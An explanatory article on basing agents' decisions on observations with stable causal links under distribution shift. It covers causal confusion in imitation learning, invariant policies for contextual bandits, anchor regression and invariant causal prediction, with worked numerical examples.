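# Invariant action selection under distribution shift: choosing observations that track stable causes

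## Policies, environments and two kinds of correlation

Invariant action selection means basing decisions only on observations whose link to the right action stays the same across settings. It matters most for systems that learn from recorded data, because they often perform well on similar data but poorly in other settings.

An agent is anything that observes and acts, such as a robot or a car's driving software. Its policy is the rule that maps what it observes to an action, or to probabilities over actions. A reward is a number that scores the result. An environment is one setting, such as a town, a hospital or a game level, with its own distribution of observations. Distribution shift is any difference between the distribution in training and the distribution in use. A factor of variation is a separate property of the world that can change, such as a pedestrian's position or the light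 at dusk.

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives an example from driving. Engineers train two neural networks by behavioral cloning, which is supervised learning of an expert driver's actions from what the expert saw. Model A receives a camera image of the windshield and dashboard, and model B receives the same image with the dashboard masked out. Both fit the recorded driving well, but only model B drives well on the road. A dashboard light comes on whenever the driver brakes, and model A has learned to brake when the light is on, treating an effect of braking as its cause.

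The example is a thought experiment, though its inventors also produced the failure in simulated control tasks and video games. They call an observed property a cause if it influences the expert's action and a nuisance variable if it doesn't. Here the pedestrian is a cause and the brake light is a nuisance variable. Both correlate with braking in the recordings, but only the correlation with the pedestrian can be relied on in other environments. The correlation with the brake light is spurious, meaning that it holds in training but can vanish or reverse elsewhere.

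### Structural causal models and interventions

A structural causal model makes this difference exact. It lists one assignment per variable, each of the form X := f(direct causes of X, U), where U is random noise that stands for everything the model leaves out. These assignments work in one direction only. Cho (2024), in *A Brief Introduction to Causal Inference in Machine Learning*, illustrates this with a hand pushing a book across a desk. A harder push changes where the book ends up, but moving the book does not change the force of a push that has not happened yet.

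A stripped-down model of the driving example, with time counted in camera frames, needs three lines:

- pedestrian(t) := pedestrian(t−1), unless someone steps into or out of the road (noise)
- brake(t) := 1 if pedestrian(t) = 1, otherwise 0
- light(t+1) := brake(t)

Suppose that in every hundred frames, a pedestrian stands in the road for ten consecutive frames. The expert brakes in those ten frames, and the light follows one frame behind, so it is on from the second frame to the eleventh. The expert is braking in nine of the ten frames with the light on. Anyone who looks only at the recordings will conclude that the light predicts braking with 90 percent reliability.

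An intervention replaces one line of the list and leaves the others unchanged. If somebody rewires the dashboard so that the light is always on, the third line becomes light := 1. The second line stays the same, so the expert still brakes in ten frames out of a hundred. The probability of braking given that the light is seen on, P(brake | light = 1), is 0.9, but the probability when the light is switched on by intervention, P(brake | do(light = 1)), is only 0.1. For the pedestrian, the two probabilities are equal.

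A hard intervention sets a variable to a constant, while a soft intervention changes the function or the noise in a line. Many distribution shifts are soft interventions. Suppose the fleet moves to a town where pedestrians cross quickly and stay in the road for only two frames. Only the first line changes. The expert still brakes for every pedestrian and the light works as before, but the expert is now braking in only one of the two frames with the light on, so the light's reliability drops from 90 to 50 percent.

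Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Causal Representation Learning*, make the same point with weather stations. Altitude influences temperature. Austria and Switzerland have different distributions of altitude, so the joint distribution of altitude and temperature differs too. The distribution of temperature at a given altitude should be nearly the same in both, because the same physics produces it. The reverse relation, altitude given temperature, has no such stability, since it depends on how many high stations each country has. In general the joint distribution factors into one term per assignment:

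P(X₁, …, Xₙ) = P(X₁ | causes of X₁) × … × P(Xₙ | causes of Xₙ)

Each term is a mechanism. Under the principle of independent causal mechanisms, changing one mechanism does not change the others. Schölkopf and colleagues also hypothesize that small shifts usually alter only a few mechanisms. If they are right, some relationships should remain stable across environments, and a policy can use them by relying on an invariant set, which is a set of observed variables given which the reward or the expert's action has the same distribution in every environment.

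This remains an assumption about which shifts will occur. Cho shows that no learner can be safe against all of them. For any yes-or-no prediction, one can construct an environment that swaps the probabilities of the two answers, so that a better fit to the training data gives worse predictions there. Model B would also fail in a town where drivers brake only when the road is empty.

### Three origins of spurious correlation

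Some spurious correlations come from a hidden confounder, an unobserved variable that influences both an observation and the action or reward. In a textbook example, the frequency of storks predicts human birth rates in Europe reasonably well. Economic development may drive both, and adding storks would not raise the birth rate. *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (2023) describes a human driver who hears honking that the cameras cannot record. Suppose the honking makes the driver brake and also makes people on the sidewalk turn their heads. A policy trained on the video to imitate the driver may then brake when people turn their heads, even when they are turning toward a street musician.

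A hidden common cause can also hurt performance without creating a misleading cue. Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim (2022), in *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders*, consider drone recordings of highway traffic that capture the cars' positions and speeds but not the tail light of the car in front. The human driver uses that light, and the reward depends on it. In their toy version with binary variables, the expert always earns a reward of 1, while a clone that perfectly reproduces the recorded relation between traffic and acceleration earns 0.5 on average. The clone lacks the information it needs to match the expert, because the expert's action in this toy model is statistically independent of everything the drone recorded.

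The brake light's correlation with braking comes instead from the agent's own earlier action. Braking in one frame turns on the light in the next, and because people brake for many frames in a row, the light predicts the next action. Other traces of past actions work the same way. A driving policy that receives the car's speed can learn that a stopped car stays stopped, and one that receives a history of observations can learn to repeat its last action.

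Researchers dispute whether this is a causal problem. De Haan and colleagues describe the previous state and action as a confounder. Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, object that nothing is hidden in these experiments. When every variable is observed, and the data are unlimited and cover every situation, behavioral cloning converges on the right policy. They blame finite data and policy classes too limited to represent the expert. The three-line model partly supports their view, because the recordings do contain frames in which pedestrian and light disagree, and a learner that also fitted those frames would rely on the pedestrian. But only two in every hundred frames are like this, and a small light in a fixed place is much easier to detect in an image than a person. The objection is correct about the definition of a confounder, but it makes little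 difference to an engineer with finite data.

The way people collect data can create a correlation that exists nowhere else. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several groups trained networks to detect the disease in chest X-rays. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) rebuilt a typical training set. The 408 positive images came from an online collection drawn largely from scientific publications, and the more than 112,000 negative images came from a single American hospital. Any difference between the two sources therefore coincided perfectly with the diagnosis. On X-rays from other hospitals, the networks lost half their predictive performance. One cue they used was the marker that shows which side of the body is which, because its style differed between the sources. When the researchers swapped the markers between a positive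 and a negative image, the predicted odds of disease fell for the positive image and rose for the negative one.

Taking both positive and negative images from one Spanish region did not solve the problem, and models trained on that set also did poorly elsewhere. Testing at a new hospital may not expose every shortcut either. For instance, patients were positioned differently in positive and negative images in both collections.

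### Two sources of shift

Sometimes the world changes after a model is trained. Cho describes a diagnostic model trained in the winter of 2021, when COVID-19 was rampant, and still in use in the winter of 2024. The disease still produces the same symptoms, but far fewer coughing patients have it, so the model overestimates their risk. The lighting around a robot may likewise change, or someone may nudge its camera.

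The other source is the learner itself. When a clone takes over the car, its policy replaces the second line of the driving model, and its own actions start to determine what it sees next. Under the policy "brake if the light is on", the car sets off with the light off, so it does not brake, the light stays off, and the car hits every pedestrian in its path. If something turns the light on, the car brakes and never stops braking. Spencer and colleagues note that several driving projects have encountered this latching effect. The town, the pedestrians and the wiring are the same as in training, but the change of driver alone is enough to bring the car into states that the expert never visited.

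Errors of this kind can compound. Suppose a clone disagrees with the expert at a rate of ε per step on the expert's own states, and runs for T steps. At each step it has a chance of about ε of entering unfamiliar states, where in the worst case it errs at every remaining step. The total number of mistakes can therefore grow in proportion to T²ε, whereas independent errors would total only Tε. With 100 steps and an error rate of one in a thousand, the worst-case bound is 10 mistaken steps instead of 0.1. If the expert sometimes visits every state the learner will reach, the recordings contain examples of recovery and the bound grows only in proportion to T. Spencer and colleagues also found that plain cloning did very well on the simulated benchmarks then in common use, which they considered too easy to show the problem.

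### Why held-out accuracy misses both

Engineers usually judge a model on held-out data, which are recordings set aside before training. This gives a fair estimate of future accuracy as long as future data come from the same distribution. But held-out recordings come from the same towns and hospitals as the training data, so they cannot show how the model would perform if conditions changed. The expert is also driving in every frame, so they cannot show where the learner would have steered. In the three-line model, the policy "brake if the light is on" is wrong only in the first frame of each braking stretch and the first frame after it. It therefore scores 98 percent on held-out data, even though it never brakes for anyone when it drives the car.

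Real systems show the same gap. Li, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, studied nuScenes, a dataset of recorded drives used to compare planned paths with the ones human drivers took. A small network given only the car's own motion and a driving command, with no camera input, missed the human path by 0.35 meters on average. Two leading camera-based systems that also received the car's motion missed it by 0.37 and 0.46 meters. Feeding one of these systems blank images barely changed its plans, while a false speed reading of 100 meters per second made them absurd. Part of the reason is that 73.9 percent of the data is driving straight ahead, where continuing as before is nearly always right. But the cameraless network's planned paths hit the edge of the road 2.93 percent of the time, against 2.47 and 1.59 percent for the camera-based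 systems, and the comparison with human paths does not measure this.

Better held-out accuracy can even accompany worse behavior. *BPP* (Sobol Mark, Liang and colleagues, 2026) trained a simulated robot to enter a seven-digit password, a task that requires tracking how many buttons it has pressed. Adding a training objective that rewarded the network for predicting this number raised accuracy on unseen expert recordings. On the robot's own runs, however, accuracy fell from 86 to 18 percent, and the success rate fell from 56 to 19 percent. The objective targeted the right quantity, but the network could still infer it from features that occur only in expert recordings. *BPP* concludes that the bottleneck is how much of the space of possible histories the demonstrations cover.

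Such failures still occur in robotics. In *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation*, Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026) list recent cases, including general-purpose policies that base their actions on the camera's viewpoint and ignore the instruction. They call these failures a persistent hazard of imitation learning. The problem does not show up on every test. In the same paper, for example, GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, reached 99.6 percent on the simulated manipulation benchmark LIBERO-Plus with prompt engineering alone.

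### Channels, variables and factors

"Choosing observations" can mean several things, depending on the options. A sensor channel is the stream from one device, such as a camera, a microphone or a speedometer. Choosing among channels means connecting, disconnecting or covering them. This is imprecise, because one channel usually carries both causes and nuisances. For example, a car's speed matters for deciding when to brake, but it also reflects whether the car was braking a moment ago.

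A measured variable is a named, recorded quantity, like altitude in the table of weather stations or blood pressure in a patient's file. Here, choosing means keeping some variables and dropping others. With n variables there are 2ⁿ possible selections, and the difficulty is finding the right one.

Factors of variation are properties of the world, and a camera records their combined effect. Schölkopf and colleagues write an image as X = G(S₁, …, Sₙ), where the S are the underlying causal variables and G is an unknown function that mixes them into pixels. A small change in one factor can alter many pixels, and a change in the lighting can alter all of them. Masking the dashboard works for model B because the brake light sits in one fixed patch of the image. A factor like lighting isn't confined to a patch, so a learner has to separate it from the other factors before it can ignore it.

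De Haan and colleagues tested how much the separation matters. They ran their method, which searches for the inputs a policy should keep, on MountainCar, a simulated car that has to climb a hill. The policy received three numbers, including the previous action, which was a nuisance input. In a second version, they applied a fixed random rotation to the numbers, which loses no information but mixes all three into each input. The rotation lowered the reward from −137 to −145 when trial runs guided the search, and from −140 to −165 when questions to the expert guided it. Dropping any rotated input to remove some of the previous action also discarded information the policy needed.

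## When ignoring unstable observations improves transfer

Suppose engineers know which measured variables keep a stable relation to the reward. Dropping the others discards information that was useful in training, so it improves transfer only under certain conditions. In *Invariant Policy Learning*, Saengkyongam, Thams and colleagues (2021) worked out these conditions for contextual bandits. In each round of a contextual bandit, the agent observes some variables, picks one action and receives one reward. Its actions don't affect later observations, so every shift comes from the environment.

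### A bandit with several environments

The model has four assignments:

- U := s_e(X, U, noise)
- X := h_e(X, U, noise)
- A := g_π(X, noise)
- R := f(X, U, A, noise)

X stands for the observed variables, U for the hidden ones, A for the action and R for the reward. X and U can each contain several variables, which can influence each other as long as the influences don't form a cycle. In a medical example, X could be a patient's recorded features, U unmeasured genetic factors, A the dose of a drug and R the patient's response. The environment e could be the continent where the patient lives.

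The subscripts show what can change. The environment affects how X and U arise, and the policy π determines the action. The function f has no subscript, so two patients with the same X and U respond alike to the same dose on every continent. The relation between X and the reward can still differ between continents. An agent that cannot observe U has to average over it, and that average depends on how X and U are related in that environment.

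The aim is to find the policy with the highest worst-case value, which is its expected reward in the environment where it does worst:

V(π) = min over all environments e of E[R | policy π, environment e]

The minimum covers environments that are missing from the training data, so we cannot determine it from the data alone. An invariant set addresses this problem. To define one, Saengkyongam and colleagues draw a graph with an arrow from each variable to the variables it influences. They add a node for the environment, with arrows into every variable whose assignment differs between environments. They then apply d-separation, a rule for determining from the graph whether one variable can still carry information about another once certain variables are known.

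The rule covers every path between the two variables. Knowing C closes a path if C is a link in a chain (B → C → D) or a common cause (B ← C → D). If two arrows meet at C (B → C ← D), the path stays closed while C and everything downstream of C are unknown, and learning C can open it. A set of observed variables is invariant if, under a policy that uses only these variables, knowing them closes every path between the environment and the reward.

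The expected reward, given the values of an invariant set, is therefore the same in every environment, so the best action for each combination of values is too. Among policies that use this set, the best one in training is also the best in every other environment. Its average reward can still vary, because favorable values are more common in some environments. The model also assumes that every combination of observed values can occur in every environment, so the agent never has to extrapolate.

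### A worked example

One example in the paper has two observed variables, one hidden variable and two actions:

- U := noise
- X₁ := γU + noise
- X₂ := α + noise
- R := β₁X₂ + U + noise for action 0, and β₂X₂ − U + noise for action 1

The numbers γ and α depend on the environment, while β₁ and β₂ are fixed. Several paths lead from the environment e to the reward R. Conditioning on X₂ closes the paths e → X₂ → R and e → X₂ → A → R. The path e → X₁ → A → R disappears if the policy ignores X₁. On the path e → X₁ ← U → R, two arrows meet at X₁, so the path is closed unless the agent conditions on X₁. A high value of X₁ suggests a high U where γ is 1 and a low U where γ is −1. The set {X₂} is therefore invariant, and no set containing X₁ is.

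Saengkyongam and colleagues state this example only in symbols, so the numbers below, and everything calculated from them, are not from their paper. Let U and the noise in X₁ and X₂ be standard normal, with α = 0, β₁ = 1 and β₂ = −1. The reward is then X₂ + U for action 0 and −(X₂ + U) for action 1, plus noise that averages to zero. The agent should choose action 0 when it expects X₂ + U to be positive.

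A policy that uses only X₂ has no information about U, which is zero on average, so it chooses action 0 when X₂ is positive. Its average reward is the mean of |X₂|, which is √(2/π) ≈ 0.798. This value does not depend on γ, so it is the same in every environment.

Now take a policy that sees both variables and learns in an environment with γ = 1. There X₁ is U plus noise of equal variance, so the best estimate of U is X₁/2. The policy chooses action 0 when W = X₂ + X₁/2 is positive. For two jointly normal variables Y and W with mean zero, the average of Y × sign(W) is √(2/π) × Cov(Y, W) / sd(W). With Y = X₂ + U, the two ingredients are:

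- Cov(Y, W) = 1 + γ/2
- Var(W) = 1 + (γ² + 1)/4

The policy's expected reward in an environment with any other γ is therefore

0.798 × (1 + γ/2) / √(1 + (γ² + 1)/4)

The two policies break even when the fraction equals 1. Squaring both sides gives 1 + γ + γ²/4 = 1 + γ²/4 + 1/4, so γ = 0.25. The last column of the table shows the reward of a policy that sees both variables and is optimal for that particular γ.

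| γ in the new environment | Policy on X₂ alone | Policy on X₁ and X₂, trained at γ = 1 | Best policy for that γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.798 | 0.977 | 0.977 |
| 0.25 | 0.798 | 0.798 | 0.821 |
| 0 | 0.798 | 0.714 | 0.798 |
| −1 | 0.798 | 0.326 | 0.977 |
| −2 | 0.798 | 0 | 1.070 |

The unstable observation starts to do harm before its correlation with the reward vanishes. At γ = 0.1, for example, X₁ still contains a little information about U, but the policy gives it a weight of 0.5 when the right weight is about 0.1. At that weight, the extra noise does more harm than the information does good.

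### What the guarantees require

Saengkyongam and colleagues prove two guarantees for the best invariant policy, meaning the one with the highest training reward among all policies that use an invariant set. One guarantee is that, if an invariant set exists, this policy earns at least as much reward in every environment as the best fixed action, which is the best an agent can do without observations. This holds because choosing the best action for each observed value cannot be worse than choosing one action for all values, and the best choices do not change between environments.

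Other policies have no such protection. In the worked example, either fixed action earns zero on average. When γ is −3, the policy that relies on X₁ earns −0.213, so a doctor who prescribed the same dose to everyone would do better.

The stronger guarantee, that no policy, invariant or not, has a higher worst-case value than the best invariant policy, needs two further assumptions. One is that every hidden variable directly influences the reward. Without it, there may be several invariant sets and no way to tell which is best. The paper describes a case with four observed variables in which {X₁, X₄} and {X₂, X₃} are both invariant, but no set of three or more is. The pair that gives the better policy in the training data may give the worse one in a new environment. The assumption rules this out by ensuring that one invariant set contains all the others.

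The other assumption is that for every possible environment, there is a possible one with the same distribution of observed variables in which the unstable observations are not linked to the hidden variables. Saengkyongam and colleagues call this a confounding-removing environment. In the worked example, it is one with γ = 0, where X₁ is pure noise. No policy can achieve more than 0.798 there, so if such an environment is possible, 0.798 is also an upper limit on any policy's worst-case value. The distributions have to match because the confounding-removing environment might otherwise have an easier mix of patients, and a high value there would not limit how well a policy could do in harder environments.

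This condition is sufficient but not necessary. Suppose γ can only be 1 or −1, so that the confounding never disappears. The observed variables have the same distribution in both environments. The expected reward of action 0 is X₂ + X₁/2 in one and X₂ − X₁/2 in the other, which averages to X₂. A policy's mean reward across the two environments therefore cannot exceed 0.798, so neither can the lower of its two rewards. The policy that uses only X₂ again has the best worst-case reward.

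If the environments differ only mildly, however, with γ always between 0.5 and 1.5, the policy that uses both variables earns at least 0.871, and ignoring X₁ lowers even the worst-case value. Ignoring X₁ improves the worst case only if the correlation can become weak enough, or reverse, in an environment the agent may meet.

It also matters whether the worst case is the right standard. Suppose γ is 1 for some patients and −1 for the rest. The policy trained at γ = 1 has the higher average reward if more than about 72 percent of patients have γ = 1, even though it does much worse for the rest. A company choosing which advertisement to show may accept this, but a hospital may not.

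In simulations with the same causal structure and three actions, Saengkyongam and colleagues trained an invariant and a non-invariant policy on 10,000 rounds from two or six environments. They then tested both in new environments and measured their regret, which is the shortfall from the best policy for each environment. Only the invariant policy's regret stayed within a bound, and the difference could be large in environments far from the training ones. These simulations follow the theorem's assumptions, so they confirm the mathematics but do not show that real shifts are this strong. On real dosing records for the blood thinner warfarin, the two approaches did about equally well.

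### When using everything is already optimal

The problem in the worked example arises because U is hidden. If the hospital measured U, the best policy would choose action 0 when X₂ + U is positive, and it would earn 1.128 in every environment. X₁ adds nothing once U is known, so a learner with enough data would give it no weight, and nobody would have to identify it as unstable or remove it.

Saengkyongam and colleagues prove in general that if the observed variables account for the environment's whole influence on the reward, then the full set of observed variables is invariant. In that case, pooling the data from all environments and maximizing the expected reward yields a policy with the best possible worst-case value. With unlimited data, a single training environment would be enough.

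The condition can hold even if the engineers don't measure everything that affects the reward. A hidden variable does no harm if, for example, it is unrelated to the observed variables and has the same distribution in every environment. Hidden variables cause problems when they make the relation between the observations and the reward depend on the environment.

Finite data can mislead a learner even when nothing is hidden, though, as Spencer and colleagues argued in the case of behavioral cloning. The bandit result assumes that the learner can estimate the expected reward accurately for every action and every combination of observed values. If it cannot, restricting the inputs may still help, but the theorem does not cover that case.

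### Invariant variables that are not causes

An invariant set can include variables that do not influence the reward. Saengkyongam and colleagues give an example in which the hidden variable U influences a third observed variable, X₃. The environment has no direct effect on X₃, so {X₂, X₃} is invariant. X₃ can serve as a measurement of U because it depends on U in the same way in every environment.

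In the worked example, let X₃ be U plus standard normal noise in every environment. A policy that uses X₂ and X₃ then earns 0.977 in all of them, compared with 0.798 for X₂ alone. An engineer who kept only the causes of the reward would drop X₃ and lose this gain. X₁ and X₃ are both effects of the hidden variable U, and they have the same relation to it when γ is 1, but the environment can change how X₁ responds to U.

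Being a cause isn't always enough for invariance. If X₁ also influenced the reward directly, there would be no invariant set, because ignoring X₁ would leave the path e → X₁ → R open and observing it would open the path through U. The guarantees would then give no guidance on which policy to choose.

The definition can also be too strict. Saengkyongam, Pfister and colleagues (2023), in *Effect-Invariant Mechanisms for Policy Generalization*, consider environments that change the reward directly. In their example e is either 1 or −1, T is 1 if a patient receives treatment and 0 otherwise, and the outcome is

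Y := 2e + X + U + T(1 + X) + noise

Patients in one environment do better than similar patients in the other whether or not they receive treatment, so no set of variables is invariant in the full sense. But treatment changes the expected outcome by 1 + X in both environments, so a doctor who treats exactly the patients with X above −1 makes the right choice in either one.

In the 2023 paper, a set of variables is effect-invariant if the effect of each treatment, given those variables, is the same in every environment. Effect-invariance is enough for a policy to do better than the best fixed treatment, and to be worst-case optimal if the environments differ enough. A choice between actions depends only on the difference between their rewards, so anything that changes all the rewards equally does not affect it. In the example with γ, the hidden variable U does affect the choice, because it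 raises the reward of one action and lowers that of the other.

The best treatment can stay the same while the size of its benefit changes. According to the paper, this weaker form of stability is not enough to prove these guarantees.

### Shifts of limited size

The same trade-off appears in regression, where the aim is to predict a number Y from observed variables X and the prediction error takes the place of the reward. Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues (2018), in *Anchor regression*, start from a known result about linear causal models. Suppose a shift can set the observed variables to any values, however extreme, but leaves the assignment for Y alone. The coefficients with the smallest worst-case squared error are then the causal ones, which describe how Y responds to interventions on X:

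b_causal = argmin over b of max over shifts of E[(Y − bX)²]

Ordinary least squares minimizes error on the training distribution, so the causal coefficients can never do better there and may do much worse. But the error of ordinary least squares can grow without limit as the shift gets larger. Neither method suits an engineer who expects moderate shifts.

Anchor regression is a compromise between the two. It needs an anchor, which is a recorded variable that nothing else in the model influences, such as the hospital or the experimental batch behind each record. The method chooses the b that minimizes

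E[((1 − P)(Y − bX))²] + λ · E[(P(Y − bX))²]

Here Y − bX is the prediction error. If the anchor is the hospital, P replaces each error with the average error in the same hospital. The first term measures how much errors vary within hospitals, and the second penalizes nonzero average errors within each hospital. Setting λ = 1 gives ordinary least squares. Setting λ = 0 removes all differences between hospitals before fitting the model. As λ grows, the method approaches instrumental-variable regression, which recovers the causal coefficients if the anchor affects Y only through X.

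Rothenhäusler and colleagues prove that this objective equals the worst-case squared error over a class of shifts. These shifts point in the directions in which the anchor moved the training data, and are up to √λ times as large as those the anchor produced in training. An engineer can therefore use a guess about the size of future shifts to choose λ.

Their main example has an anchor that is −1 or 1 with equal probability and a hidden variable H:

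- X := anchor + H + noise
- Y := X + 2H + noise

The causal coefficient is 1, since raising X by one unit raises Y by one unit. Ordinary least squares gives about 1.67, because X also contains information about H. Removing the anchor's influence gives 2, and anchor regression with λ = 5 gives about 1.29. The table shows the mean squared errors these equations imply when a constant shift in X replaces the anchor.

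| Size of the shift in X | λ = 0 (b = 2) | Ordinary least squares (b ≈ 1.67) | λ = 5 (b ≈ 1.29) | Causal coefficient (b = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 3.22 | 4.02 | 5.00 |
| 1 (as in training) | 4.00 | 3.67 | 4.10 | 5.00 |
| √5 ≈ 2.24 | 8.00 | 5.44 | 4.43 | 5.00 |
| 5 | 28.00 | 14.33 | 6.06 | 5.00 |

The causal coefficient's error never changes, but it is the highest of the four until the shift is fairly large. Ordinary least squares beats the causal coefficient for every shift smaller than 2, twice the size of the shifts in training. With λ = 5, anchor regression beats the causal coefficient up to a shift of about 3.5. Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, ran similar synthetic experiments and also found that causal features gave the best accuracy only after a strong shift.

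The direction of a shift matters as much as its size. If H moves by an amount t in the same example, the error of the causal coefficient becomes 5 + 4t², compared with 3 + t² for b = 2. The causal coefficient is worse at every t because it doesn't use the information X contains about H. Rothenhäusler and colleagues found the same pattern in a similar model. Anchor regression can protect against shifts in hidden variables, or in Y itself, only if the anchor also moved them in the training data.

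Saengkyongam and colleagues suggest extending this kind of compromise to bandits and reinforcement learning. A policy would then give an unstable observation less weight without ignoring it. In the worked example, a small positive weight on X₁ would be better than none if γ were sure to stay well above zero.

### Adapting to a shift

So far the agent has had to choose one policy and keep it in every environment. An agent that knows how the environment has changed can do better. In the example with γ, an agent that learns that γ is −1 can reverse the sign of the weight it gives X₁ and earn 0.977, while the fixed policy on X₂ still earns 0.798. Such an agent should use X₁ whenever γ differs from zero.

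Adapting requires more knowledge than keeping an invariant policy. An agent with an invariant policy needs to know only how X₂ relates to the reward. To adjust the weight on X₁, it must also work out how X₁ depends on U and how U affects the reward of each action. Richens and Everitt (2024) prove more generally, in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, that an agent that adapts well to a sufficiently large set of shifts must have learned a causal model of its environment.

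The agent has a policy of the form π(action | observations, σ), where σ describes the shift. It receives no further training after the shift. The shifts are local interventions or random mixtures of them. A local intervention changes the value of a variable by a rule that does not depend on any other variable, such as setting it to a constant, adding a fixed amount or swapping yes and no.

The proof reconstructs the causal model from the agent's decisions. Suppose treatment is better by 3 units under a first intervention and worse by an unknown amount under a second. An observer asks the agent what it would do if one of the two interventions occurred at random, and varies the probabilities. If the agent's decision switches when the second intervention has a probability of 0.6, the unknown amount must be 2, because 0.4 × 3 = 0.6 × 2. Richens and Everitt show that enough of these switching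 points determine the graph and the probabilities for every variable that influences the agent's utility, including variables the agent never observes.

For an agent that is always optimal, the reconstruction is exact in almost all environments. The exceptions need finely tuned parameters, such as ones that make a variable change how much the utility varies but never its average. If the agent's regret is small but not zero, the error in the reconstructed probabilities grows in proportion to the regret, and weak causal links may be missing. Conversely, an approximate causal model is enough to find policies with low regret.

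The theorem relies on two assumptions. First, the best policy must differ between some environments, because otherwise the agent would have nothing to adapt to. Second, the agent's decision must not affect the variables that determine its utility, as when a doctor assesses a patient's risk but does not treat the patient. In *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025) dropped the second assumption and proved a similar result for agents whose actions change their surroundings, such as a robot that moves through a factory and uses tools.

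Some kinds of transfer are impossible without causal information. Suppose a disease causes a symptom. A painkiller that suppresses the symptom leaves the disease as common as before, so a good diagnostic system should treat the symptom's absence as weaker evidence that a patient is healthy. If the symptom caused the disease instead, the painkiller would make the disease rarer. Data on how often the two occur together usually fit both accounts. Richens and Everitt conclude that a system cannot adapt to all such shifts unless its training data or a further assumption establishes the direction of causation.

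These results don't show that an invariant policy contains a causal model. The guarantee for the rule "choose action 0 when X₂ is positive" covers changes in γ and α, but not interventions on every variable. If the average of U rose from 0 to 3, an agent that knew this could earn about 3 by always choosing action 0, while the fixed policy would still earn 0.798. The theorem also concerns the information an observer could extract by querying the agent about many shifts. It does not show that a neural network stores the model in a form people can read.

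An agent often does not know which shift has occurred. Richens and Everitt point out that this makes the task harder, so the same causal knowledge is still necessary. The agent also needs evidence about its new surroundings. *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) describes a planner for this situation. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, models step-by-step decisions by an agent that cannot see the full state of the world. The planner represents each possible shift as an intervention on a causal model and maintains a belief, which is a joint probability distribution over the current state and the environment. For plans with a fixed number of steps, the value of a belief keeps the mathematical form that standard planning methods require, so those methods still work.

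In the worked example, an agent could discover γ in a similar way. After choosing action 0, it can subtract X₂ from the reward to get a noisy reading of U. Over many rounds, the correlation between these readings and X₁ shows whether γ is positive or negative. Until it has seen enough rewards, the agent has to act without knowing whether a high X₁ indicates a high or low U. The policy that uses only X₂ earns 0.798 from the first round, without feedback from the new environment.

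## Testing which observed variables are invariant

The guarantees for invariant policies assume a known invariant set. Engineers rarely know the causal graph, so they usually have to find such a set using data from several environments. Statistical tests can show whether a set looks invariant in those environments, but we still have to assume that it stays invariant in others.

### Invariant causal prediction

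Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, developed the basic method for a problem without actions, where the aim is to find the direct causes of a target variable. The data must be grouped by environment, but nobody needs to know what differs between the groups. The method assumes that the target responds to its direct causes in the same way everywhere:

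target := constant + fixed weights × direct causes + noise

The noise must be independent of the causes and have the same distribution in every environment. Everything else may change. A fast version of the procedure works as follows:

1. Pick a subset of the observed variables, beginning with the empty set.
2. Pool the data from all environments and fit a linear regression of the target on that subset.
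3. Compute the residuals, meaning the prediction errors.
4. Test whether the residuals have the same mean and variance in every environment. The test gives a p-value, the probability of differences at least this large if there were really none. Reject the subset if the p-value is below a threshold such as 5 percent.
5. Repeat this for every other subset.
6. Return the variables that appear in all the subsets that passed.

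The weather stations can serve as an illustration, with invented numbers in standardized units. Suppose a researcher wants to explain temperature, and also has data on the electricity that nearby homes use for cooling:

- altitude := noise, with variance 1 in a flat country and 4 in a mountainous one
- temperature := −altitude + noise with variance 1
- cooling := temperature + noise with variance 1

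With equal amounts of data from both countries, and plenty of it, the residuals have these variances:

| Subset | Flat country | Mountainous country | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No variables | 2.00 | 5.00 | Rejected |
| Altitude | 1.00 | 1.00 | Passes |
| Cooling | 0.70 | 0.85 | Rejected |
| Altitude and cooling | 0.50 | 0.50 | Passes |

Altitude alone passes because the residuals are then just the noise in temperature's assignment. Altitude and cooling together also pass, because homes in both countries respond to temperature in the same way. Altitude is the only variable in both passing subsets, so the method correctly returns altitude.

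Peters and colleagues prove that, with a 5 percent threshold, the method has at least a 95 percent probability of returning only direct causes. The set of true causes is one of the subsets under test, and the test wrongly rejects it at most 5 percent of the time. Whenever it passes, no variable outside it can appear in all the passing subsets. The guarantee therefore holds for any number of subsets, although testing thousands of hypotheses normally requires a stricter threshold.

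In simulations with 100 settings and 1,000 datasets for each, the rate of false selections stayed within the 5 percent limit, while for the competing methods it reached 40 percent or more.

The guarantee does not cover missed causes. An empty set satisfies it because it contains no false causes, and the method often returns an empty set. With only one environment, for example, the empty set automatically passes the invariance test, so the method returns no variables. In the same simulations, invariant causal prediction was the best method for recovering the exact set of causes in 23 of the 100 settings, while a method that uses non-Gaussian noise was best in 54.

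The mechanism that generates the target must also stay the same across environments, and hidden variables that influence both the target and its causes can invalidate the basic version of the method. These violations often make every subset fail the invariance test, so the method again returns nothing. If a wrong subset happens to pass, the method can return a false answer.

### Choosing a subset for prediction

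A stable variable is worth keeping for transfer even if it isn't a cause. Rojas-Carulla, Schölkopf and colleagues therefore kept the tests but changed the last step in *Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning* (2015). Among the subsets that pass, their method chooses the one with the lowest prediction error on held-out training data.

In the weather example, that is altitude and cooling together, with a mean squared error of 0.5 instead of 1. The difference is greatest when all environments are identical. Invariant causal prediction then returns the empty set, so the only prediction left is the target's average, whereas the method of Rojas-Carulla and colleagues uses every variable.

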